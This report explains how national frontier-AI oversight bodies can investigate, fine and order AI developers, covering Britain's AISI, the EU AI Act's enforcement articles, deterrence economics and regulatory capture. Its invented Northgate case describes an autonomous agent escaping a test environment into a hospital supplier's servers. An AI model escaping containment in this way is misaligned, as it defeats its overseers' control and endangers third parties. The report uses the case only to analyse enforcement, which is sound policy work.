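# Accountability and Sanction Powers of National Frontier-AI Oversight Bodies

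## What an AI oversight body is and who holds it to account

Several governments have set up public bodies to monitor the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Some can test a model and report what they find. A few can also order the developer to fix the model, fine the company or keep the model off the market. This difference is hard to see while developers cooperate, but when a test finds something dangerous and the company disagrees, only the bodies with these further powers can compel it to act.

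Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models but has no enforcement powers. The government founded it in November 2023, and its staff have since found dozens of vulnerabilities in new models before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. For part of 2026, that goodwill was not enough, because the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from examining leading models and AISI had no legal means of its own to end the block. Testing had resumed by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

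A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator". It added that a company that cooperates only by choice can still withhold a new model until after its release, keep quiet about incidents, or do nothing when the public body disagrees with it about a model's safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found the same position in all but one of eleven jurisdictions with a testing institute. The exception was the European Union, whose AI Office has enforcement powers that took effect in August 2026.

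### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term entered regulatory debate largely through *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper defines it slightly differently, as highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. The definition includes "could" because many of the proposed precautions apply before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper acknowledges that this definition is too imprecise for a statute. Legislators have since used measurable thresholds, such as a developer's revenue or the amount of computation used in training. California's law, for instance, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

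An oversight body is a public body whose job is to monitor frontier-AI developers, whether or not it can punish them. An evaluation institute, such as AISI, is an oversight body that tests models and gives advice but has no power to compel developers.

A sanction is a legal consequence for breaking a rule or an order. Sanctions range in severity from a published finding of breach, through fines, to criminal penalties. A corrective order is a binding instruction to fix, restrict, suspend or withdraw a model. A body that can issue such orders but cannot punish disobedience can do little more than advise.

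### Two directions of accountability

Developers answer to the oversight body for what they build, and the oversight body answers to other institutions for how it uses its powers. Both relationships fit the definition of accountability that Mark Bovens (2007) gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

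Scholars have argued over whether the definition should include its last element, the possibility of consequences, since one could say that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens kept it because, in his view, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing over information, even if no one ever imposes them. He chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" to include informal ones, such as a minister's forced resignation or the bad publicity of a hostile hearing. The definition excludes two things that people often confuse with accountability. It excludes transparency because publishing documents does not put anyone in front of a particular forum. It also excludes control in advance, because a superior who tells an official what to do is directing the official, whereas accountability looks back at what the official has done.

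Bovens was writing about public authorities, but his definition can usefully be extended to private developers. A company that lends AISI a model for testing has no legal duty to do so. Bovens allows for self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits, but the company can withdraw from this one. AISI can ask questions and form a judgement, but any consequences are reputational. This accountability is weak and lasts only as long as the company wants it to. An evaluation institute can therefore be properly accountable itself without holding anyone else firmly to account. AISI, for example, answers to ministers and, through them, to Parliament.

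A body with real powers faces several forums at once. Three of them matter most for AI oversight.

A **legislature** can question the body about almost anything, including why it missed an incident, whether it spends its money well, and whether its policy makes sense. In parliamentary systems, the question usually goes to the responsible minister, who then questions the body. The consequences are political. Members can press for a resignation, cut or raise the body's budget, or rewrite the statute.

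A **court** considers only whether the body acted within the law. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because judges work from detailed standards in statutes and precedents. A court can set a decision aside, which a committee report cannot do. But courts act only when someone sues, and they mostly review decisions that hurt a developer, seldom those to ignore a breach.

An **audit office**, such as the US Government Accountability Office, examines how public bodies spend money and, increasingly, whether the spending achieves results. Auditors can look at cases a regulator never opened, which partly fills a gap left by the courts. They can expose waste and recommend changes, but they usually cannot enforce their recommendations. They depend on parliament to put pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the agency. Bovens calls this indirect route "diagonal"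 accountability.

### One case in five steps

An invented case shows where each power and check applies. Suppose a country requires frontier developers to keep unreleased models inside a secure test environment and to report any escape within three days. A developer called Northgate is testing a new model as an autonomous agent when the agent escapes and gets into a hospital supplier's servers. Northgate's engineers shut it down and fix the gap, but they do not report the escape.

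**1. The body learns of the breach.** Northgate kept quiet, so the body learns of the breach from an engineer inside the company. The law therefore needs to already require developers to report incidents, so that failing to report is itself a breach, and protect employees who speak up. Britain has no such reporting duty and, in the Commons committee's judgement, gives these employees too little protection. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, former employees of AI companies told the committee about contracts and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. The audit office is the natural check at this stage, because it can count how many tips the body received and how many it followed up.

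**2. It obtains evidence.** The body sends Northgate a request for information, a formal demand for logs, internal messages and the model itself. The demand is of little use if the law allows Northgate to delete the logs beforehand or to refuse. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US government agency NTIA, cites policy analyst Alex Engler's list of what many American agencies lacked when dealing with algorithms: authority to make companies retain data, code, models and documentation; authority to subpoena that material; the technical ability to audit a system; and authority to set rules for its use. The technical ability to audit depends on staff, so a statute alone cannot supply it. Northgate can ask a court to rule that the demand exceeds what the statute permits.

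**3. It decides.** The body finds that Northgate broke the containment rule and the reporting rule. It fines the company 50 million and orders it to suspend the model until an outside assessor has checked the repaired environment. To do this, the body needs the power to impose both measures and a standard to judge Northgate against. Under the Commons committee's proposal, ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the resulting rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require outside checks of developers' safety claims, halt risky training runs and tests, delay or ban a release, and shut down a service whose risks nobody can control. The legislature's main role in Northgate's case was to write the rule, though it can question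 the decision afterwards. In Bovens's terms, a minister who telephones the body to have the case dropped is controlling it rather than holding it to account.

**4. It defends the decision in court.** Northgate appeals on three grounds: the statute covers only released models, the body never let the company respond to the engineer's testimony, and the fine is disproportionate. The court now holds the body to account. The body needs a written decision with reasons, a record of how it reached them, and enough money for good lawyers over what may be several years. It also matters a great deal whether the suspension stays in force during the appeal. If it is lifted until judgement, Northgate may have retired the model by the time it loses.

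**5. It collects the fine or enforces the order.** After winning in court, the body still needs a way to recover the debt, daily penalties for continued disobedience, and renewed access to confirm that the suspended model is off. All of this is harder if Northgate's offices and assets are abroad, which is the normal case for most countries. The Commons committee noted that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond British jurisdiction. Auditors can compare the fines a body has announced with the money it has received, and legislators can ask about the gap.

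The steps depend on one another, so small weaknesses compound. If each step succeeds four times in five, the whole sequence succeeds about one time in three.

### Too weak and too free

Giving the body every power on the list would be risky, because each power can do damage through misuse or honest error. The body may suspend a harmless model because it misread a test. The industry may capture the body, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it regulates. A government may use it against firms it dislikes, or to protect firms it favours.

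In October 2026, one critic objected that the British government's AI plans did too little, and another that they gave it too much power. When the AI minister announced new safeguards, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that they contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*). Less than two weeks later, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an article on an opinion site, attacked a clause that the government had just proposed for a cyber security bill. Smith read the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Both complaints are reasonable, because a government can announce safeguards that bind nobody and, in the same programme,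 propose a clause that leaves ministers too free.

The usual safeguard against political misuse is independence, which can be formal or practical. Formal independence is protection from political or industry direction that is written into law, such as a long fixed term for the head of the body, limits on dismissal, and a budget that does not depend on a minister. Practical independence is how freely the body actually makes decisions. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, judge it by signs such as how often staff move between the regulator and politics or industry, how often the regulator has contact with either, and who influences its budget.

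Gilardi and Maggetti report a comparison of 16 European regulators in which formal independence accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in practical independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was freer in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less free. They conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for practical independence. With only 16 cases, though, the comparison could easily miss a real but moderate effect.

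Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied the question using a larger sample of 321 chief executives from 87 regulators in Western Europe. They measured how quickly the executives turned over and how often one left within six months of a change of government. By these measures, formal independence did make an important difference, as did the strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors who must agree before a government can act. In one example that bears directly on sanctions, Portugal's government declined to reappoint the head of its competition authority after he had quarrelled with ministers over aggressive measures against former state-owned utilities.

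The larger study is the better guide to political interference, and it suggests that legal protections are worth writing down even if they do not fully prevent it. It is of little help with industry capture, because a regulator who never annoys the industry may keep the job for years. This gap matters for AI bodies because an institute that needs companies' permission to see their models has a reason to stay on good terms with them, however well the law shields it from ministers.

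More scrutiny does not always help. Bovens warns of accountability excesses as well as deficits. Accountability forums such as legislatures and courts apply different criteria, so a legislature may blame a body for acting too slowly in a case where a court later faults it for acting too hastily. He adds that overly strict democratic control can turn agencies into "rule-obsessed bureaucracies", and that a heavy emphasis on preventing abuse can produce so much procedure that agencies become less effective.

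## Theory: when a threatened sanction is believed

A developer that is thinking of breaking a rule will consider both the maximum fine in the statute and how likely the oversight body is to find out, win in court and collect the money. The standard way of combining the size of a penalty with its likelihood comes from Becker's (1968) essay on ordinary crime, *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect breaking it to benefit them more than spending their time and resources on something else.

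Suppose a breach brings a gain G, and the offender has to pay a penalty F with probability p. On average, the offender ends up with

p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF.

Someone who cares only about this average, whom economists call risk neutral, has nothing to gain from the breach once

pF ≥ G, which is the same as F ≥ G/p.

The expected sanction is pF, where p is the probability that the regulator discovers the breach and completes every later step needed to collect the fine F. This is usually well below the probability of discovery alone. In the Northgate case, p was about one third.

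### Three ceilings compared

A hypothetical developer can earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before it finishes the safety tests the law requires. It thinks it has a 0.3 chance of being fined. To deter it, the fine must be at least $500 million divided by 0.3, or about $1.67 billion, which is more than three times the gain.

The table compares three possible maximum fines. The first uses the percentage in the European Union's AI Act, and the other two use daily penalties, as some American bills do.

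| Ceiling | Maximum fine | Expected sanction at p = 0.3 | Expected sanction at p = 0.9 | Lowest p that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of a $20 billion turnover | $600M | $180M | $540M | 0.83 |
| $1M a day for 180 days | $180M | $54M | $162M | none |
| $10M a day for 90 days | $900M | $270M | $810M | 0.56 |

At p = 0.3, all three fall well short of $500 million. At p = 0.9, the first and third are high enough to deter this breach, but the second can't deter it at any p because the largest possible fine is smaller than the gain. If a legislature doubled the first ceiling while p stayed at 0.3, the expected sanction would rise to only $360 million. Tripling p under the original ceiling would raise it to $540 million.

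Delay lowers all of these figures. If appeals take four years and the developer can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a $600 million fine costs it 600/1.1⁴, or about $410 million, in today's terms. That is less than the gain from releasing early, so the developer would do so even if it were certain to lose. At p = 0.3, the expected sanction is about $123 million. A statute can cancel this effect by requiring the developer to pay interest at a realistic rate or to deposit the money while it appeals.

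The $500 million is the least reliable number in the example. The oversight body cannot observe what an early release is worth, and the developer may not know either. If early customers tend to stay, a lead of a few months could be worth several times as much. Setting the maximum fine as a percentage of turnover does not solve this, because the maximum then depends on the company's size rather than its gain from the breach. A start-up with a turnover of $1 billion and the same $500 million at stake would face a maximum fine of $30 million.

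### Certainty, severity and error

In the formula, halving the probability of a penalty (p) and doubling its size (F) leaves the expected penalty unchanged. Becker showed that this leaves deterrence unchanged only for people who are neutral about risk. People who dislike risk respond more to a larger penalty, while those who enjoy it respond more to a higher probability. He noted that judges and others with courtroom experience generally thought certainty mattered more than severity, and he cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States that mostly supported this view. Those estimates cover crimes such as burglary and car theft, so they are weak evidence of how companies with legal departments respond to sanctions.

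If the size of a fine and its probability are interchangeable, the cheapest policy is a huge fine that the state seldom has to impose. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, explain that raising a fine costs the state almost nothing, while raising the probability takes inspectors and investigators. They also show that when p is fixed, the best fine in the basic model is the harm divided by p, because the offender then goes ahead only if the gain is greater than the harm. If early release would cause $2 billion of harm, the fine at p = 0.3 would be about $6.7 billion. The smaller fine of G/p, or $1.67 billion, is just enough to stop this developer. A legislature that has already decided nobody should release an untested model can treat G/p as the minimum.

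The policy of rare, enormous fines works less well when the oversight body makes mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell point out that both kinds of error weaken deterrence. Letting a guilty company off lowers the expected fine for breaking the rule. Fining an innocent one makes obeying the rule more expensive, which narrows the difference between obeying and breaking it. If the body wrongly fines compliant developers 5 percent of the time, the developer in the example compares a 0.3 chance of paying if it breaks the rule with a 0.05 chance if it obeys. The fine needed to deter it then rises from $1.67 billion to $500 million divided by 0.25, or $2 billion. AI testing is young enough that a body could easily misread a result, so spending on better tests also helps deter violations.

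The wording of the rule also affects p. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to run a named test. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, because regulators know too little to write good rules, and moving towards rules over time. This is sensible, but it makes sanctions less credible in the early years, when the body will often have to prove that a developer, who knows the model much better, fell short of a standard that nobody has defined precisely.

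### Orders that remove the gain

A fine lets the developer earn its $500 million and takes money away later, whereas a corrective order that stops the release prevents the developer from earning any of the $500 million it has not yet earned.

Assume the gain arrives evenly over ten months, at $50 million a month, and the developer expects an order to take the model off the market after one month. The order would reduce the gain from breaking the rule to $50 million. At p = 0.3, a fine of about $167 million is then enough to deter the developer, and even the smallest of the three ceilings allows a fine of that size. However, the effect of an order also depends on how likely the developer thinks it is. If the developer sees only a 0.3 chance of the order, its expected gain is still $365 million.

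The order also needs a penalty for disobeying it. In this example, the developer earns about $1.7 million for each day the model stays on sale, so it would profit from ignoring the order if the penalty were $1 million a day, but lose heavily if it were $10 million a day. Disobedience is also much more likely to be detected than the original breach, because anyone can check whether a model is still on sale, while a skipped test may stay hidden for years.

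An order must come before release to have much effect on a model that people can download. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023, Meta shared the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only with researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites.

### Companies that cannot pay

All these calculations assume that the company has the money to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that could cause more harm than they could pay for. He observed that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either takes everything they have.

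In his model, a company spends x on care, and spending more lowers the probability of an accident, q(x). If an accident causes harm L, the best level of care for society minimises x + q(x)L. A risk-neutral company whose assets A are smaller than L will minimise x + q(x)A instead. It therefore takes too little care, and the gap grows as its assets shrink.

In an invented example, a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $150 million safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would reduce society's expected harm by $500 million. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the measure would reduce its expected loss by only half a percent of $20 billion, or $100 million. This is less than the measure costs, so the developer does not pay for it.

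The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If our developer skips the measure, it faces an expected loss of 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million. Adopting the measure costs $150 million and means it owes nothing even if an accident happens, so the measure is worthwhile. A company with assets below $15 billion would still save money by skipping the measure, because its expected loss would be less than $150 million.

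The state can also punish a dangerous act before it causes harm. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives an example of someone who gains 50 from an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If punishment comes only after harm occurs, the threat deters only people with assets of at least 500. If the state reliably fines the act itself at 100, which is the expected harm, the threat deters anyone with at least 50. This is a good reason to punish developers for skipping tests or hiding incidents, since the fine for a missed test can be far smaller than the harm from a disaster. Such fines work only if the oversight body notices the missed test. When a firm could cause great harm but has few assets, Shavell thinks an injunction, a court order forbidding the activity, may be best.

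*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examined two other remedies, both of which have drawbacks. Requiring companies to have large assets before they take part in a risky activity can shut out smaller firms that ought to be allowed in. Compulsory insurance makes companies more careful if insurers can see how careful they are, and less careful if insurers cannot. An insurer could check whether an AI developer had run a test, but would find it much harder to tell whether managers had taken the result seriously.

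The 1986 paper also considers making parent companies liable for their subsidiaries and threatening individuals with prison. The threat of prison can still deter an executive whose company has no assets left to lose. Because imprisonment is expensive for society, Polinsky and Shavell would use fines first and turn to prison only when the offender's money runs out.

### A ladder of sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed arranging a regulator's responses as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, where most cases should end. If that fails, it sends a warning, then imposes civil and criminal penalties, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

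The theory assumes two kinds of company. Some break rules through ignorance or carelessness and will fix the problem when a regulator points it out. Punishing them immediately makes them defensive. Others are calculating and will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator often cannot tell which kind it is facing, so it starts gently and learns from how the company responds. Persuasion works better when everybody can see that the regulator has harsher measures available.

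Anderljung and colleagues discuss most of the sanctions that an AI version would need, though they do not set them out as a pyramid. A possible ladder looks like this:

1. The body publishes a finding that names the developer and the breach, as financial regulators in Europe and the United States already do.
2. It orders the developer to fix the problem by a deadline.
3. It imposes a fine, or a daily penalty until the developer complies.
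4. It suspends the model.
5. It revokes the developer's licence or, where there is no licensing system, closes the national market to it.
6. It acts against the people responsible, by barring them from the industry or referring them for prosecution.

The fifth step matters most to countries whose developers are all foreign. A government may be unable to seize a company's assets abroad, but it can threaten the company's sales in the country. A body might reasonably take the last step, barring individuals, earlier, because removing one executive does less harm to users than closing a service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can bar individuals from the work it regulates, for example a researcher who falsified trial records, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from running listed companies.

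If an oversight body has no mid-level sanctions, its most severe sanction is less credible too. Suppose a body can publish findings and shut a service down, but cannot impose fines, and a developer reports an incident two weeks late. A published finding is too mild, and the developer knows that shutting down a service used by hospitals and banks would be absurd. If a shutdown would cost the developer $5 billion but it thinks there is a 1 percent chance of one, the expected sanction is $50 million. A 50 percent chance of a $200 million fine would amount to an expected sanction of $100 million, twice as much, even though the fine is one twenty-fifth of the cost of a shutdown.

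The middle steps also keep suspension from looking like an overreaction, because a body that has warned and fined a developer without effect can show a court and the public why suspension is necessary. Polinsky and Shavell give another reason to keep penalties proportionate, which is what they call marginal deterrence. If kidnapping and murder carry the same sentence, a kidnapper has less reason to spare the victim. Likewise, if a late incident report brings the same suspension as a concealed one, a developer that has missed the deadline may as well conceal the incident.

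The pyramid assumes that the regulator has time to escalate step by step. The idea grew out of industries such as nursing homes and mining, where regulators deal with the same companies year after year and can usually recover from a first mistake. An AI developer, however, might release dangerous model weights, and that release could not be undone. An AI law would therefore need to let the oversight body skip steps when the danger is severe and a court can review the decision quickly.

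### Why a regulator might not punish

The body itself strongly influences p. By the time it decides a case, the breach has happened and punishment cannot undo it. Bringing a case takes money and staff time and uses up goodwill, and the state has more to lose when it depends on the company. A government may run public services on the developer's models, hope to host its next data centre or, like Britain, need its permission to test new models. A developer in that position can expect leniency, whatever penalties the statute allows.

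The body's best reason to punish a breach even when doing so is costly is to deter later ones. Suppose it would cost the state $30 million to pursue a developer, and letting it off would encourage one extra breach every year, each causing $10 million of harm. Dropping the case is cheaper over one year, but over five years the extra breaches cause $50 million of harm, so pursuing it is the better choice. A reputation for punishing breaches depends on other developers seeing what happened, so a confidential settlement loses much of the benefit. That reputation also builds slowly in an industry with so few companies. If a body handles one serious case every three years, backing down once may damage its reputation for a long time.

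Ministers often plan less than five years ahead. A government wants developers to believe it will punish breaches strictly, but after a breach, with an election coming or the company threatening to invest elsewhere, it would rather be lenient. Developers can see this in advance. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) that independent agencies can solve this problem. A government that delegates a task only to save itself work should choose someone who shares its aims, but if it delegates to make a long-term promise believable, it should choose someone free to resist its short-term wishes. Central banks are the familiar example, because a government facing an election is tempted to push for lower interest rates.

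For AI, this points to a body with strong formal independence, which decides individual cases without asking a minister. Hanretty and Koop's finding that legal protections reduce political interference gives the argument some support, and the Commons committee's proposal for a separate regulator fits it quite well. Separating enforcement from AISI has the further advantage that the institute would not have to fine the companies whose cooperation it needs for its tests. But a legislature can always repeal an agency's independence or withhold its funding. Delegation helps by making leniency slower and more visible, but it does not make leniency impossible.

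Capture by the industry is a separate danger. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, considers it a major concern for any new AI agency because the leading firms have so much money and political influence. Its main example is the FDA. By one 2022 estimate, fees from companies applying for approval fund 65 percent of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years and reports to the companies on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. It meets with the industry much more often than with the public.

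These arrangements show how an industry could gain influence, but they do not prove that the FDA makes worse decisions as a result, and an agency without fee income might have too few staff to enforce anything. If the legislature set a levy to fund an AI body, with no negotiation over what the money buys, the body would keep the income and the industry would lose some of its influence. Capture is hard to see from outside because the law, including the maximum fine, stays the same while investigations get slower, the body accepts weaker explanations, and p gradually falls. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the right to bring cases themselves. In AI, that would raise difficult questions about trade secrets and about test results that explain how to do something dangerous.

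### Approval before release

The FDA is also the leading example of a stronger power, the power to keep a new drug off the market until the agency approves it. AI Now calls this the agency's "big stick." By contrast, AI Now thinks the largest technology firms can treat penalties from bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission as a routine expense.

Delay helps a developer when the regulator has to prove a breach and collect a fine, but hurts it when the developer needs approval to sell its model. In the example above, each month of delay in approval costs the developer $50 million, so it has a strong reason to hand over the test results and answer questions. If a timid or overworked regulator does nothing, an approval requirement also keeps the model off the market, whereas a system of fines leaves it on sale. This protection is lost if the statute treats silence as consent after a deadline.

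Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) give another reason to act early. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which Microsoft helped to fund, they conclude that supervision after the event no longer manages risk once AI systems act on their own. Regulation normally assumes that the people in charge can foresee and control what their systems do, but with autonomous systems they often cannot. The study mainly concerns businesses that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, so it supports approval for frontier developers only indirectly.

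One objection to requiring approval is that people go without a product that may be useful and safe while the agency deliberates. Officials also have a reason to be too slow, since the public will blame them for approving a harmful product but will seldom hear about a good one they delayed. Congress introduced the FDA's fees in 1992 largely to pay for faster reviews, and those fees helped create the financial dependence that worries AI Now. An AI agency would face the same pressure to move quickly, and probably more, because a few months matter more in AI than in medicine.

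Error is the more serious difficulty. Shavell argued in 2003 that the state should act before harm occurs if it knows more about a danger than the people creating it, as when it has learned that an insecticide causes cancer. If it knows less, it should wait until the harm shows how dangerous the act was. This counts against having an AI agency judge models in advance, because developers know far more about them. But waiting is a poor alternative when the harm could be enormous and the company could not pay for it. The developers may not know the dangers either, since new capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody yet had a thorough set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Without good tests, an agency will block some safe models and approve some dangerous ones.

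It is also harder to say what approval should apply to for AI than for a drug, which enters the market on a particular day. AI Now asks whether the law would cover every company that builds an AI system for its own use, in which case Walmart would count as an AI company. A rule that covers only public releases avoids that problem but misses incidents before release, such as the escape of Northgate's agent during testing. Anderljung and colleagues give similar reasons for considering licences for development as well as release: someone could steal a model before its release, and a developer may use it internally for a long time.

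They would confine licensing to the most dangerous activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other methods look inadequate, and they thought the models of 2023 did not justify it. Both objections support that limit. Licensing is most valuable where a release cannot be reversed or the possible harm exceeds anything the developer could pay. For an ordinary model that the developer can withdraw within a day, a quick suspension order with a large daily penalty would give the body much of the same leverage, and a mistaken order would be easier to correct.

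## Legal texts: the European Union's powers over AI model providers

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer can normally release a frontier model without asking for permission, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can question the developer, test the model, order changes and impose fines. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and uses them through its AI Office.

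The Act has separate rules for models and systems, and the AI Office has different powers over each. According to the European Commission's guidance, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A chatbot, for example, is a system that uses a language model to write its answers.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law (Article 53). Most must also keep technical documentation (Article 53) and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it (Article 54). Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test for and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft (Article 55).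 The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### From a question to a fine

An investigation usually starts with a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows the Commission to request the documents a developer has to keep and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach, but it must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false answers. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request.

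In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only when dialogue is not enough. It nevertheless sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining the power to do so, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq.

If the answers are insufficient to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92*. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, even if it suspects no breach. An alert requires at least a simple majority under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex. In either case, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states but has no veto.

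*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for cases involving AI models. It lets the European Commission, when testing a model, demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can specify a minimum speed so that the developer cannot stall the tests with a slow connection. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did. Britain's AISI has none of these legal powers.

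The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must first consider their ties to any developer, including contracts in the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

*Article 93* allows the Commission to "request" that a developer comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are effectively orders, because a developer that does not comply can be fined.

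Oddly, the Commission must meet a stricter condition to order a developer to reduce a risk than to order it to withdraw a model. Before ordering risk reduction, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. It can order a withdrawal by showing only that this is "necessary and appropriate". The general EU principle of proportionality should prevent the Commission from ordering a withdrawal to avoid the stricter condition, but a developer and the Commission could argue for years about what the principle requires.

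The compliance order also does not cover Article 55. Suppose Northgate's model was already on sale in the EU when its agent escaped from a test, and the company reported nothing. The Commission could fine Northgate for breaching Article 55. But it would have to evaluate the model before ordering a more secure test environment, unless Northgate offered to make the change. It could restrict sales without an evaluation, but that is a much harsher step.

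A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may make these binding and close the case. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. Commitments can fix a problem quickly, but if the Commission closes a case without finding a breach, other developers learn little about what it would have punished.

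Article 94 of the AI Act gives developers procedural rights through Article 18 of an older EU regulation on product safety checks. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it. Before deciding, the authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip this step in urgent cases. A recital reproduced on Springlex, an unofficial online edition of EU law, describes these rights as a safeguard where the AI Act's own procedures do not go far enough.

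### What refusing or lying can cost

Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

- It breached the relevant provisions of the Act.
- It failed to answer a request for information or documents, or answered falsely, incompletely or misleadingly.
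- It did not carry out a measure requested under Article 93.
- It refused access for an evaluation.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made, including those in the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. The €15 million limit applies only when turnover is below €500 million.

Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 has no such tier. Under a 1 percent ceiling for refusals, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion that had hidden a serious breach would risk a fine of up to $200 million by refusing access, but up to $600 million if an evaluation exposed the breach, so it could save money by refusing. Article 101 sets the same 3 percent ceiling for both, which gives the developer much less reason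 to refuse.

Article 101 is weak against continued disobedience because neither it nor the procedural regulation clearly gives the Commission power to impose a "periodic penalty payment" on a model developer. Such a charge grows until the company complies. Article 101 mentions these payments in its sentence on how to set the amount, and the procedural regulation sets time limits for them. If a developer ignored an order to withdraw a model, the Commission could fine it, but might have to bring another case if the developer still refused.

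### Deadlines, files and emergency orders

The Commission adopted the procedural rules for AI models on 20 July 2026, and they took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The draft the Commission published in October 2026 covers only AI systems.

Before fining a model developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages, plus evidence. That is a short time to answer a technical case, although the Commission can extend it. In April, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) by CCIA Europe, which represents computer and communications companies, argued for significant improvements to the draft.

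After receiving the preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file unredacted, and they may not share it with their client. No one on the developer's side can see the Commission's internal documents. These limits protect rivals who gave evidence, but they make the defence harder because the engineers who know the model best cannot read all the evidence about it.

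The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the five years begin when it ends. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or for access to the model, restarts the five-year period. However often the period restarts, the Commission must impose any fine within ten years, not counting time when a case about the decision is before the Court of Justice.

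Suppose a developer skips a required test on 1 September 2026, and the Commission sends its first request about it on 1 March 2030. The Commission then has until 1 March 2035 to impose a fine. Another request in 2034 would restart the five years, but the outer limit would still be 1 September 2036. After a fine becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and that period can restart too.

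These rules stop a developer from escaping a fine by dragging out the investigation, but delay can still weaken the fine's deterrent effect. At the 10 percent annual return used earlier, a $600 million fine paid ten years after the breach is equivalent to about $230 million paid at the time of the breach.

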